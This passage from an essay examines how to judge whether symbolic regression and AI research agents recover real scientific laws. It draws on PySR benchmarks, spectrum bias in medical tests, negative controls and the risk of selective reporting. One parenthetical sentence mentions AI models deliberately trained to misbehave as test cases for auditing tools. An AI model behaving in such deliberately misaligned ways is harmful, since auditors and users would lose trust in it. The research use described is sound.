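N is the number of measurements, k is the number of adjustable constants in the law, and V is the variance of the law's values over the measured range. C is the law's complexity, defined as the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the trivial formula seemed than the law before anyone saw the data.

For a law with V = 1, k = 3 and C = 20, the limit on the typical error is about 2.8 with 400 measurements, nearly three times the law's own variation, and about 1.4 with 100. If C is 40 instead, the limit with 400 measurements is about 2.1. The true limit can be lower than the formula gives, because another wrong formula may overtake the right one at a smaller error than the trivial one does.

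According to *Bayesian symbolic regression* (2025), quite different formulas describe the same data about equally well close to the limit, so a user who sees this has some warning. *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a method can still tell which variables matter when it can no longer recover the exact law.

Real programs can fail well before this limit. AI Feynman had stopped recovering more than half of its textbook equations by the time noise reached 1 percent, many of them at much lower levels. The formula therefore helps identify which features matter, but testers have to run a particular program to find where it stops working.

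### Finding where a method stops working

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) openly relies on the calibration argument, but it also provides much of what is needed to check the resemblance. It has 10,000 public formulas and 1,000 secret ones, and testers can vary the number of variables, the formula length, the noise, and the amount and range of the data.

They ran these tests on PySR, Cranmer's symbolic regression program, using the Feynman equations. It recovered nearly all the equations with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Noise steadily lowered its success rate and extra data raised it, but Kahlmeyer and colleagues consider equation length the main obstacle. PySR recovered 29 percent of the secret formulas, and none of the other four symbolic regression programs recovered more than 5 percent.

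*LLM-SRBench* (2025) tested PySR on other material, including rewritten versions of the Feynman equations. Together the two benchmarks give very different pictures of one program:

| Test set | Equations that PySR recovered |
|---|---|
| 40 Feynman equations, five samples per variable | 96.5% |
| Secret formulas in ERBench | 29% |
| Rewritten Feynman equations | 8% |
| Invented physics equations | 5% |
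| Invented equations in chemistry, biology and materials science | 0% |

The benchmarks used different settings, so the exact gaps between them don't mean much. But someone who saw only the first row would badly misjudge how PySR does on the others. Its formulas in the last three rows often predicted the numbers well, so checking the fit would not have revealed the failures.

A method's success can depend on the range of the data, even when the law stays the same. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave two programs points from the curve y = eˣ − x³ over an interval ten units wide, and the programs found the formula more often for some positions of the interval than for others. Even for y = x², some programs trained in advance on example formulas recovered the formula reliably only when the data covered a range like the one in their training.

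Features can also interact. A program that copes with noisy data when the formula is short, and with long formulas when there is no noise, may fail on long formulas with noisy data. Testing combinations of features is therefore better than changing one at a time from an easy starting point. The results would form a table of success rates, in which a user could look up the rate for a new problem's combination of features.

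The user can place most of the problem on that map beforehand by measuring the number of variables, the amount and range of the data, and, roughly, the noise, but cannot measure the length of the unknown law. The user can therefore conclude only that if the law has three operations or fewer, and the data are like those in the tests, PySR would probably have found it. If PySR returns a short formula that fits, the law may be that short, or the formula may approximate a longer law that PySR had little chance of finding.

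## What medicine learned about testing on clear cases

A program that recovers nearly all short formulas and almost no long ones doesn't have a single success rate, because its score depends on which formulas are in the test. Medical tests also work better on some patients than on others, and researchers have measured how far a poor choice of patients can distort the results.

### How doctors measure a test

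Two numbers describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. A patient with a positive result needs a different number, the positive predictive value, which is the share of people with positive results who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of people with negative results who don't have it. Both predictive values depend on how common the disease is, as well as on the test's sensitivity and specificity.

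Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, imagine a doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. About 10 percent of the doctor's patients with symptoms such as a sore throat have such an infection. In one report, which compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopedic clinic, the test had a sensitivity and specificity of 97 percent. At those rates, if the doctor tested 1,000 patients with symptoms, 97 of the 100 with an infection would test positive, and so would 27 of the 900 without one. A positive result would be right 78 percent of the time. In another report, on the general population, the same test had a sensitivity of 72 percent and a specificity of 92 percent. At those rates, the doctor would get 72 correct positives and 72 false ones,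 so a positive result would be right only half the time.

The diagnostic odds ratio combines sensitivity and specificity into one number. It divides the odds of a positive result among people with the disease by the odds among people without it:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] / [(1 − specificity) / specificity]

A useless test scores 1. The same imaginary infection test scores about 1,050 in the first report and about 30 in the second.

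### Why clear cases make a test look good

Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) identified two reasons why many diagnostic tests had seemed promising at first but later proved worthless. Researchers had often tried the tests on too narrow a range of people, both with and without the disease, which can make sensitivity and specificity look better than they are. They had also failed to keep the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis, so that one could influence the other.

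The range of patients matters because tests mostly go wrong on borderline cases. A small error in measuring blood sugar can change the diagnosis of someone near the cutoff for diabetes, but not of someone far above it. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this for a population in which 20 percent of people had a disease. When the underlying measurement varied smoothly across the population, sensitivity was 85 percent and specificity 95 percent. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity was 98 percent and specificity 99 percent. Researchers can create such a gap by taking their patients from a hospital and their comparison group from the community. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes the people in such studies as "the sickest of the sick", who raise the sensitivity, and the "healthiest of the healthy", who raise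 the specificity.

One of Ransohoff and Feinstein's examples was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein whose level often rises in people with bowel cancer. They thought a better choice of patients might have prevented both the early optimism about the test and the later disappointment.

The test can perform very differently among ordinary people than in a hospital. Stevens, Mackay and Cullen (1975), in *Carcinoembryonic antigen in an unselected elderly population*, tested blood taken in 1969 from 956 elderly residents of an Australian town and followed their health for four years. Of the 44 people who tested positive, 6 died of cancers associated with CEA. Such cancers also developed in 18 of the 912 who tested negative. On these figures, the test detected only 6 of 24 cancers, and about 14 percent of its positive results were correct. The sensitivity is probably slightly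 understated, because some of the cancers may not have existed in 1969. Fifteen of the 44 people who tested positive were heavy smokers, who would be missing from a very healthy comparison group.

Later estimates for bowel cancer are better but still modest. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* puts the pooled sensitivity of CEA at 53 percent and its specificity at 86 percent, and rates 40 percent of its 151 studies at high risk of bias in how they selected patients. Patient selection remains a problem. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*, a 2026 review, warns that some studies used healthy controls while others used patients with harmless bowel disease.

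### How large the distortion is

In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues measured the effect of such flaws in 184 studies of 218 tests. They compared studies of the same test with and without a particular flaw. Case-control studies, which recruit people with the disease separately from people without it, gave diagnostic odds ratios three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients. If a test's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent, overestimating the odds ratio threefold makes both appear to be about 87 percent.

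Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis with 487 studies from reviews that the earlier team had not used. The table shows how many times as high the diagnostic odds ratio was in studies with each flaw as in studies without it, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The reference test is the one researchers use to decide who really has the disease.

| Flaw | Lijmer and colleagues | Rutjes and colleagues |
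|---|---|---|
| Separate recruitment of people with and without the disease | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | Severe cases and healthy controls: 4.9 (0.6–37.3); other case-control designs: 1.1 (0.4–3.4) |
| Different reference tests for different patients | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Reading one test while knowing the result of the other | 1.3 (1.0–1.9) | 1.1 (0.8–1.6) |

The figure of 4.9 comes from only five studies of two tests. The overestimate was severe for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. Unlike Lijmer's team, Rutjes and colleagues also allowed the effect of each flaw to vary between reviews, which widened their confidence intervals. Together, the two studies suggest that testing on extreme cases can greatly inflate estimates of accuracy, but how much depends on the test.

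The choice of patients can also make a test look worse. In studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, the odds ratio was half as high as in studies that chose them by symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues suggest that the referred patients may be mostly doubtful cases, because doctors may not order the test for people who almost certainly have the disease or almost certainly don't.

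Sometimes the choice of patients makes little difference to a test's measured accuracy. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled nine studies of tests that look for the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. Sensitivity was 77 percent and specificity almost 100 percent. Excluding the four studies that used separate control groups changed these figures only to 80 and 99 percent. One likely reason is that the bacterium's DNA is rare in people without tuberculosis, even those with other spinal diseases, so easy controls could hardly improve the specificity. But with only five studies left, the interval for sensitivity ran from 59 to 92 percent, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect of the choice of controls.

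Changing the reference test mattered far more. When Ye and colleagues used only studies that diagnosed the disease by growing the bacterium in a laboratory, specificity fell to 62 percent. They think this is mostly because such cultures miss many real cases, so some of the DNA test's correct positive results count as false positives.

### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

A spectrum effect is a real difference in a test's accuracy between groups of patients. Spectrum bias is the mistake of measuring accuracy on one mix of cases and expecting it to hold for another. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" because the measured accuracy may be correct for the people in the study.

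Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, define bias more narrowly, as occurring when the likelihood ratios also differ between groups, because the same result should then change a doctor's estimate of the chance of disease by different amounts. They studied 1,781 women who had a smear test for cervical cancer. Among women attending for routine screening, sensitivity was 70 percent and specificity 94 percent, and a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by about 12. Among women referred to a clinic after an abnormal smear, sensitivity was 93 percent and specificity 60 percent, and a positive result multiplied the odds by only 2.3. In these routine readings of the smears, age also affected sensitivity and specificity, but after allowing for other factors, Elie and Coste found no clear effect of age on the likelihood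 ratios. When pathologists reread the smears without knowing the women's history, age did affect the likelihood ratios, which no longer clearly differed between the screening and clinic groups.

Their distinction is a matter of degree. The likelihood ratios for a positive and a negative result together determine the sensitivity and specificity of any informative test, so if sensitivity or specificity changes, at least one likelihood ratio must change too. The change matters to a doctor only if it is large enough to affect a decision.

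In these terms, the drop in PySR's success from short to long equations is a spectrum effect. Reporting its high success rate on short equations is legitimate, but relying on that rate for a system whose law may be much longer introduces bias.

### The same arithmetic for laws

Suppose a method finds 95 percent of easy laws and 30 percent of hard ones. On a test with 90 easy laws and 10 hard ones, its expected score is

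0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5%

If users then apply it to problems of which 20 percent are easy and 80 percent hard, its success rate is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%

Known laws tend to be the easier ones to find, so a test made from them will probably resemble the first mix. (AI models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, as test cases for auditing tools, may be unusually clear cases too.)

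If the testers report the two rates separately, users can recalculate the average for their own mix. But the rate for hard laws would come from only ten cases. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Even if the rate for easy laws is exactly right, the success rate on the users' problems could then be anywhere from about 24 to 71 percent. Testers who expect mostly hard problems in use should put many more hard laws in the test, even if this lowers the overall score.

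Testers can also make a law easier to rediscover by giving away part of the answer. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Unsatz*, point out that most tests of equation discovery fix the variables, supply a list of possible terms or provide a law to modify. They withheld this help on 80 simulated systems, so AI agents had to decide what the model should contain. Nine language models solved between 21 and 60 percent of the systems. In another experiment, agents that already had a correct program for a related system solved the new one in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. Some of the agents with correct programs had found those programs themselves, so part of the gap may be due to their greater ability rather than the help.

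A user who has just received a formula needs to know how likely it is to be real, which is the equivalent of a medical test's positive predictive value. Suppose people run the method on 1,000 datasets, 100 of which hold a law it could in principle find, and it reports a false law on 20 percent of the other 900. At the 43 percent success rate, it reports 43 real laws and 180 false ones, so only about 19 percent of its reported laws are real. If it also returns wrong formulas for the 57 laws it misses, the share falls to about 15 percent.

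| Method | Share of reported laws that are real |
|---|---|
| Finds 43% of laws, false report on 20% of the other datasets | 19% |
| Finds every law, false report on 20% of the other datasets | 36% |
| Finds 43% of laws, false report on 2% of the other datasets | 70% |

Even a method that never missed a law would be wrong most of the time in this example. Reducing false reports helps much more than missing fewer laws, but a test that uses only known laws can't show whether a method makes fewer false reports.

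### Cases with nothing to find

Testers need negative controls to estimate the rate of false reports. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) compares negative controls in the social sciences to placebos in medicine. Researchers apply their usual analysis to a case where no effect should appear, and if an effect appears, they have reason to doubt their main result.

Rediscovery studies usually include no datasets without a law to find. AI Feynman's 100 textbook tables all came from equations. Kahlmeyer and colleagues score programs on how many hidden formulas they recover, so a program loses nothing by always returning a formula. For SciLaws-Bench, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* keeps a problem only if researchers have published an established law for it and at least one published formula beats a naive baseline. This is a sensible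 way to choose problems, but it leaves no negative controls. *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) provides a partial control by adding irrelevant variables to the data. This can reveal whether a program includes variables that don't belong in the law, but every dataset still has a law.

Symbolic regression risks producing false reports because it is good at fitting noise. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes formulas with a perfect or nearly perfect fit that had overfitted the noise. The accepted law did not perfectly fit astronomical data such as Edwin Hubble's measurements of galaxies, and more complicated formulas that fitted better were often fitting the noise. AI systems that carry out research have a similar problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of these systems, finds that their studies often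 don't compare results with what chance alone would produce. The systems can calculate statistical significance automatically but are much less able to judge whether the calculation is appropriate.

Researchers can make a simple negative control from their own data by shuffling the outcomes among cases, so that any relationship between inputs and outcomes is accidental. They then compare the fit on the real data with the fits on many shuffled versions. *Testing for no effect in regression problems* (2023) formally justifies this procedure.

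*Ranking Prompt--Plateau Correlations in Gamma-Ray Bursts with Symbolic Regression* (2026) applies the idea to a formula linking the initial flash of a gamma-ray burst, a powerful explosion in space, to a later plateau in its light. None of 100 shuffled datasets produced a formula that predicted as well as the real one. By the usual correction, the probability of such a result by chance is about 1/101, or 1 percent. However, the full analysis covered 377 sets of variables, and the shuffled runs didn't repeat all of it. A wider search finds better accidental fits, so a fair control has to search as widely as the original did.

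Shuffling also tests only whether the data contain a relationship, not whether the formula describes it correctly. A straight line would fit a slightly curved relationship much better than it would fit any shuffled version of the data.

A worthless answer can pass a test that looks reasonable. Scientists often simplify a complicated system by looking for a few variables that predict their own future, a property called closure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests closure on a description that replaces every state of a system with the number zero. This description contains no information about the system, but zero predicts its own future perfectly, and the description passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on the other five for numerical reasons. On a set of artificial systems, closure accepted 47 of 72 worthless descriptions. Adding a requirement to preserve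 certain measurable quantities eliminated all 72 and kept all 24 genuine descriptions. But when a program had to estimate the genuine descriptions, only 17 of 24 passed, so testers who use negative controls also need cases where there is something to find.

Yang and colleagues' control scene, a simulated room with ordinary physics, shows why both kinds of case are necessary. The judge rejected all three of Kimi-K3's reports on it and all three of GLM-5.3's, but none from five other models. One of those five, Gemini 3.7 Flash, stopped after about 11 turns on average and never identified a changed law in the other scenes. A model that investigates little has few chances to report something false. GPT-6-Astra's clean record is more impressive because the model also made real discoveries. But it had only three control runs, so its true rate of rejected reports could still be as high as 63 percent.

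Testers can also be wrong about which cases have nothing to find. Ray (2026), in *From Data to Laws*, tested a program that looks for conserved quantities, which stay constant as a system moves. Ray classed four systems as having such a law and five as having none, and the program reported laws for exactly those four. But one of the other five was a double pendulum simulated without friction, which conserves energy. The program therefore missed a law, although Ray counted this result as a success. A rival program reported that the square of one momentum was constant, which was false. Ray also notes that another of the five systems has a conserved average, but dismisses it as trivial.

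### Patients can be sampled, unknown laws cannot

Medical researchers can largely avoid spectrum bias by studying the kind of patients who will be given the test. They often enroll every eligible patient who arrives during a set period, so they can't pick the convenient ones. Pavlou and colleagues give an example from ultrasound scans for blood clots in the leg. One study that enrolled patients this way found a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 89 percent, while others that didn't reported a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of at least 91.8 percent.

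UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter, explains the weaknesses of the alternative, the case-control study. Such a study starts with people already known to be sick or healthy, so its cases tend to be clearer than those in practice. The researchers also decide how many sick and healthy people to include, so the study can't show how common the disease is or how often a positive result is right. A test made of known laws has the same weaknesses. Adding negative controls would show how often the method gives false reports on those controls, but the "one dataset in ten" in the example above would still be a guess.

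Developers could copy part of the medical solution by recording every dataset that people bring to their program during a year. They would learn how many variables and how much data real problems have, and roughly how noisy the data is. They could then build known-answer tests with the same mix of these features.

But medical researchers can learn who had the disease from a biopsy or years of follow-up. The developers would have no similar way to learn which of their datasets held a law, or what the law was. They could wait for scientists to work out some of the answers, but scientists would probably solve the easier problems first, so the datasets with known answers would again be an unrepresentative sample.

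## Judging an answer when there is no answer key

The calibration argument assumes that people use the same procedure on an unknown case as in the test. But testers can use the known law to judge a method's output, while users working on an unknown case have to judge it without knowing the law.

### One run, four formulas

PySR, like many symbolic regression programs, returns a list of formulas rather than a single one. For each length, the list gives the most accurate formula that the search found. (Researchers call it a Pareto front.) Suppose a run on noisy measurements of the force between two objects at distance r produces this invented list, where length counts the numbers, variables and operations:

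| Length | Formula | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 / r | 0.0900 |
| 5 | 0.98 / r² | 0.0120 |
| 7 | 0.98 / r² + 0.02 | 0.0108 |
| 9 | 0.97 / r² + 0.01r | 0.0100 |

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, complains that the usual ways of choosing from such a list have "no rigorous justification" but can radically change the result. As *AgenticEvolve* (2026) explains, PySR's rule excludes formulas with more than 1.5 times the lowest error, then picks the one that most reduces the logarithm of the error for each added symbol. Here that is 0.98/r². *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) replaces this rule with two others. One takes the formula with the lowest error, which here would be the longest in the table. The other takes the shortest formula within 10 percent of the lowest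 error, which here would be the one with the extra 0.02.

A researcher rediscovering an inverse-square law doesn't need any of these rules. They can pick out 0.98/r² at once, read 0.98 as 1 and ignore the longer formulas. On an unknown system, the missing 0.02 might be noise or a weak background force that nobody has noticed.

Knowing the answer also helps people recognize it in an unfamiliar form. In tests that *AI Descartes* (2021) reports, a program returned 0.5022qvr where the textbook law was qvr/2. It also returned an unwieldy fraction that simplifies to a textbook formula from optics, apart from a factor of 0.9979. Desmond's program once returned a formula with the constants 0.6065 and 0.3989, which are very close to 1/√e and 1/√(2π). Those exact values would make the formula the standard bell curve. With them the error fell to practically zero, so the data alone could confirm the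 guess, but only because the data contained no noise.

Researchers who already know the law also know when to stop searching. These searches are partly random, and PySR can give different results even with the same random seed. Suppose each run has a 20 percent chance of listing the right law. A researcher who would recognize the law and repeats the search up to ten times has an 89 percent chance of finding it. A user who does ten runs on an unknown system gets about two lists that contain the law, but can't tell which ones they are.

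Teams without a known formula have made up their own rules for choosing one. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) describes choosing among the results of 25 PySR runs by accuracy and then by simplicity. If the remaining formulas behaved differently, the team took the one that most resembled the output of a neural network. In *A data-driven approach for star formation parameterization using symbolic regression* (2025), the team kept the four formulas with the highest PySR scores, provided they fitted better than the best existing model. These rules may work well for summarizing data, but a high success rate for PySR on textbook laws doesn't show how often the rules pick out the true law.

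Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, tested six selection rules on lists of formulas that included the right one. They generated 100 noisy measurements from each of seven formulas. They made the test deliberately hard by adding 100 altered versions of each formula that all fitted the measurements better than the original did. None of the six rules ever ranked the true formula first. The best one put it about fifth on average, and ranking by fit alone put it about 62nd. Four of the rules did this poorly even though they had the exact noise level, which a user would have to estimate.

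A tester who already knew the formula could have found it ranked fifth and still reported a success. AI agents also have trouble choosing among formulas, and on SciLaws-Bench they often submitted worse ones than they had already tried. Knowing the answer is less of a concern in the solar-system study by Lemos and colleagues, because Newton's law scored highest and also gave the smallest error on the orbits they had held back.

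### Which procedure has the track record?

Philosophers call a similar difficulty the generality problem. According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process that is. In their example, Smith looks out of a window and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. Smith has formed a belief by sight, classified a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). People are fairly reliable at the first, probably more so at the second, and generally bad at the third. We can't use the theory to judge whether Smith's belief is justified until we specify which type of process counts.

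Conee and Feldman insist on a general principle for choosing the type of process. Otherwise, people could first decide whether a belief is justified and then pick a type with a suitable success rate. They compare this to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then looking at the winners to work out which type is suitable. They examine several proposed principles, reject them all and conclude that process reliabilism looks hopeless.

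Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, replies that the relevant type is the complete step-by-step procedure that produced the belief, together with the values of any psychological variables that affected it. Reasoning while drunk may follow the same steps as reasoning while sober, but it counts as a different type. An overview on PhilArchive describes the question as still open.

A success rate for PySR raises the same question. A single run is an example of symbolic regression, of PySR with a particular list of operations, and of PySR followed by a researcher who recognizes the answer. Lyons's proposal concerns human minds, but it seems to work here too. If the type includes every step that led to the belief, it includes comparing the formulas with a known law, so a run without that comparison belongs to a different type. Durán (2025), who applies reliabilism to scientific algorithms, considers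 how people use and maintain an algorithm as well as how they code it.

Testers need only test a procedure that a user could follow, which doesn't require solving the philosophical problem of finding the one correct type for every belief. For example, they could fix the selection rule before the run and count a success only if the rule picks the right law. Their success rate would probably fall, but it would be the rate that a user needs.

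### Prediction, units and extreme cases

The most common substitute for an answer key is to hold back some of the data and see whether the formula predicts it. This catches many formulas that merely fit noise, but accurate prediction is not a reliable sign that a law is right. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes AI agents in simulated worlds with altered physics. When the change involved drag, the agents often predicted successfully with the wrong mechanism. When it involved gravity, they often identified the right mechanism but couldn't produce stable predictions. The team had not completed all the planned runs, so these patterns are provisional.

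Users can also check a formula's units. A formula that adds a length to a time must be wrong, but checking units can't distinguish qvr from qvr/2 or show whether a law should include some function of the ratio between two lengths.

Another check is to see how the formula behaves in extreme cases. Desmond searched every short formula for the one that best describes how fast the universe has expanded, using data on 1,590 exploding stars. The winner was

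H² = θ(1 + z)^(1 + z)

where H is the expansion rate, θ is a constant and z is redshift, which is larger for light from further in the past. It ranked ahead of the Friedmann equation, the standard formula from cosmology. At a redshift of 10, far beyond the data, it makes H² about 290 billion times its present value. The Friedmann equation gives about 400 times, if matter makes up 30 percent of the universe's content. A cosmologist would reject the winner immediately.

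This check works because cosmologists already know roughly what to expect at high redshift. In other cases, the behavior at the extreme is what researchers are trying to find out. The theory of modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND), for example, changes gravity or inertia at very low accelerations instead of adding dark matter to galaxies. Astronomers who are testing whether MOND is right can't reject a formula for having or lacking MOND's behavior at those accelerations.

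### Derivation from accepted theory

King notes that many formulas may fit a small or noisy dataset equally well, but only a few will be compatible with the relevant theory. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that use this. AI-Descartes first finds formulas that fit the data, then uses a theorem prover to compare them with a set of axioms. AI-Hilbert uses the axioms during the search and can return a certificate, a calculation showing that the formula follows from the axioms.

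A small invented example shows how a certificate works. Suppose the accepted theory says that momentum is p = mv and that energy satisfies 2E = mv². Nobody has measured the speed v, and the proposed law is p² = 2mE. The certificate is

2mE − p² = m · (2E − mv²) − (p + mv) · (p − mv)

Anyone can multiply out the right-hand side to confirm that the two sides are equal. According to the theory, 2E − mv² and p − mv are both zero, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side must therefore also equal zero, which is the proposed law.

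A theorem prover can also check a formula with an odd constant without knowing the answer. It can't derive 0.5022qvr, but it can show that some other number in place of 0.5022 would make the formula derivable. *AI Descartes* reports checking five textbook formulas, of which the prover could derive one as written and the other four only with different constants.

The main limitation is that the axioms must contain everything needed to prove the law. A law that passes therefore already followed from what people believed, although finding it may still be valuable. A true law that contradicts the axioms would fail, as Einstein's theory of gravity would have failed a check against Newton's. AI-Descartes can compare rival sets of axioms to see which agrees best with the data, but someone has to supply them. Cornelio and colleagues also point out that theories in biology and chemistry are often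 less formal than those in physics, so there may be few axioms to use.

### Laws, statistics and compression

A formula can also help people store data in less space. Instead of recording every measurement in full, they can record the formula and the differences between its predictions and the measurements. The description length is the total amount of information this takes:

description length = information in the formula + information in the differences

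A longer formula increases the first term, and a less accurate one increases the second. The best formula has the smallest total, so we don't need a separate rule for how much accuracy an extra symbol must add. This rule was the best of those Soltani and colleagues tested, and Desmond used it to rank the expansion formulas.

When data are scarce or noisy, description length tends to favor formulas that are too simple. Desmond describes a case with artificial galaxy data generated from a MOND formula, where the best-ranked formulas mostly lacked the true formula's behavior at low accelerations. For the field that may have driven the early expansion of the universe, the top formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond thinks is unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. Changing the ranking to favor formulas like those in published theories gave more reasonable results, but this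 assumes that the true formula resembles ones physicists have already thought of.

In *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, Mao and Zou (2026) applied this measure to 252 relations that their discovery program had accepted, all of which had passed a test on held-out data. For each relation, they divided the size of the data without the formula by the size with it. For 216 of the 252 (86 percent), the ratio was 1 or less, so the formula saved no space. They classed these relations as statistical regularities rather than laws. The eight relations with ratios above 1.5 were all known laws or exact identities.

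The 86 percent is weaker evidence about machine discovery in general than it may seem. A single template for a fading oscillation accounted for 170 of the 252 relations, including at least 134 of the 216 that saved no space. The measure also depends heavily on precision. Mao and Zou recorded values to a millionth of their typical spread, which takes about 22 bits per measurement. A formula that explains 90 percent of the variation saves less than 2 of those bits. If the typical measurement error were 1 percent of the spread, even a perfectly correct law would have a ratio of at most about 1.43, too low for the top group. Mao and Zou acknowledge that noise can make a law look merely statistical.

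Their own results show how much the ratio depends on the data. One law, which relates a planet's speed to its distance from the Sun, had a ratio of 4.62 for Mercury and 1.22 for Uranus. The planetary data came from JPL's Horizons service, like those in the solar-system study, so they were much cleaner than raw observations. The ratio can also be high for exact relations that aren't discoveries. The third-highest was for a relation between two measurements of the same thing.

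### New experiments and EurekaBench

New experiments can distinguish laws that fit the existing data equally well, as in the example of gravity and the spring. But their results can still mistakenly support a false law or count against a true one. *NOVA* (2026) adds that testing some hypotheses may take years or require instruments that don't exist yet. An investigator also has to realize which experiment is needed.

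*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 26 research problems that scientists have only partly solved. In one, an agent has to explain how the ice in Antarctic ice shelves deforms. For each problem, the agent runs experiments, mostly in simulators, and submits an explanation, a program that makes predictions and a record of its work. AI judges then check whether the explanation satisfies basic scientific constraints and how many of the experts' questions it can answer. There are 306 of these questions, such as why ice deforms differently when compressed and when stretched.

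| | Predictive accuracy | Insight questions | Problems with a failed constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

Geng and colleagues write in their abstract that agents surpass human scientists in predictive accuracy, but on average the best two agents were slightly less accurate than the scientists. Anyone who judged by predictions alone would have rated these two agents and the scientists about equally and missed a large difference in how much their explanations accounted for.

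Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 part of the answer key on two problems by showing it the insight questions in advance. This raised the insight part of its overall score by 32.5 points on one problem and 15.8 on the other. They point out that real scientists don't know beforehand what insights a mechanism will yield. The judges' knowledge of the questions also mattered. They could run further experiments in the simulators to see what followed from an agent's explanation, and without the simulators they gave Claude Fable 5.1 22.7 percent for insight instead of 42.4.

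The comparison with scientists is somewhat unfair to the agents because some of the questions came from the scientists' own findings, and an agent got no credit for an insight that wasn't on the list. But experts who reviewed some of the submissions thought the judges had been too generous. They also found that agents left doubts unresolved. In a simulation of a fusion reactor, Claude Fable 5.1 noticed that one result might be a numerical artifact but didn't run the experiment that would have tested this.

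### Proofs and counterexamples

In mathematics, people can often check an answer completely without knowing it in advance. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point to a new position. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In 2026 a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify.

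To check a counterexample like this, someone computes the determinant and confirms that it is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to two. Once checked, the counterexample would be just as certain if it had come from a program that was wrong 999 times in 1,000. The program's reliability matters only for deciding whether its answers are worth checking.

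Proofs are usually longer, but a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. According to *NOVA*, this rules out false positives relative to the formal statement of the theorem. People still have to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

Cornelio and colleagues doubt this approach can work for science in general, because scientists have no agreed set of axioms, and even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. A law of nature also covers measurements that nobody has made yet, so no calculation on existing data can settle whether it is true.

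## Selective reporting and choices made during analysis

When people offer a rediscovery as evidence that a method is reliable, the method's earlier failures matter, because a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone. The calibration argument therefore assumes that the reported successes fairly represent all attempts. A mathematical counterexample, by contrast, is valid however many attempts failed before it.

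Failures can go missing through publication bias, which occurs when studies stay unpublished because of their results. If fifty teams each try to recover a law with a method that works one time in ten, about five will succeed, and readers may see five papers and no failures. Failures can also disappear within a single study through researcher degrees of freedom, the choices researchers make about design, analysis and reporting. In law extraction, these include the variables, the cleaning of the data, the allowed operations, the design of the network, the random seed and the stopping point. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, consider this freedom valuable, but it becomes a problem when researchers make or change their choices after they know the results.

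A few options for each setting can produce many configurations. For example, three lists of operations, two sets of units, three network sizes, two ways of smoothing the data and five random seeds make 180 configurations.

### Twenty configurations

Suppose each configuration has a 10 percent chance of recovering the law, independently of the others. A team that tries twenty will get at least one success with probability

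1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The table shows how strongly a reported success then supports the claim that the method is reliable. As in the earlier example, the reader starts with a probability of 0.2 that the method is reliable. A reliable method recovers the law in 95 percent of attempts and an unreliable one in 10 percent. The paper reports that the method recovered the law but doesn't mention any failures.

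| Configurations tried | Chance that an unreliable method succeeds at least once | Probability of reliability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.38 |
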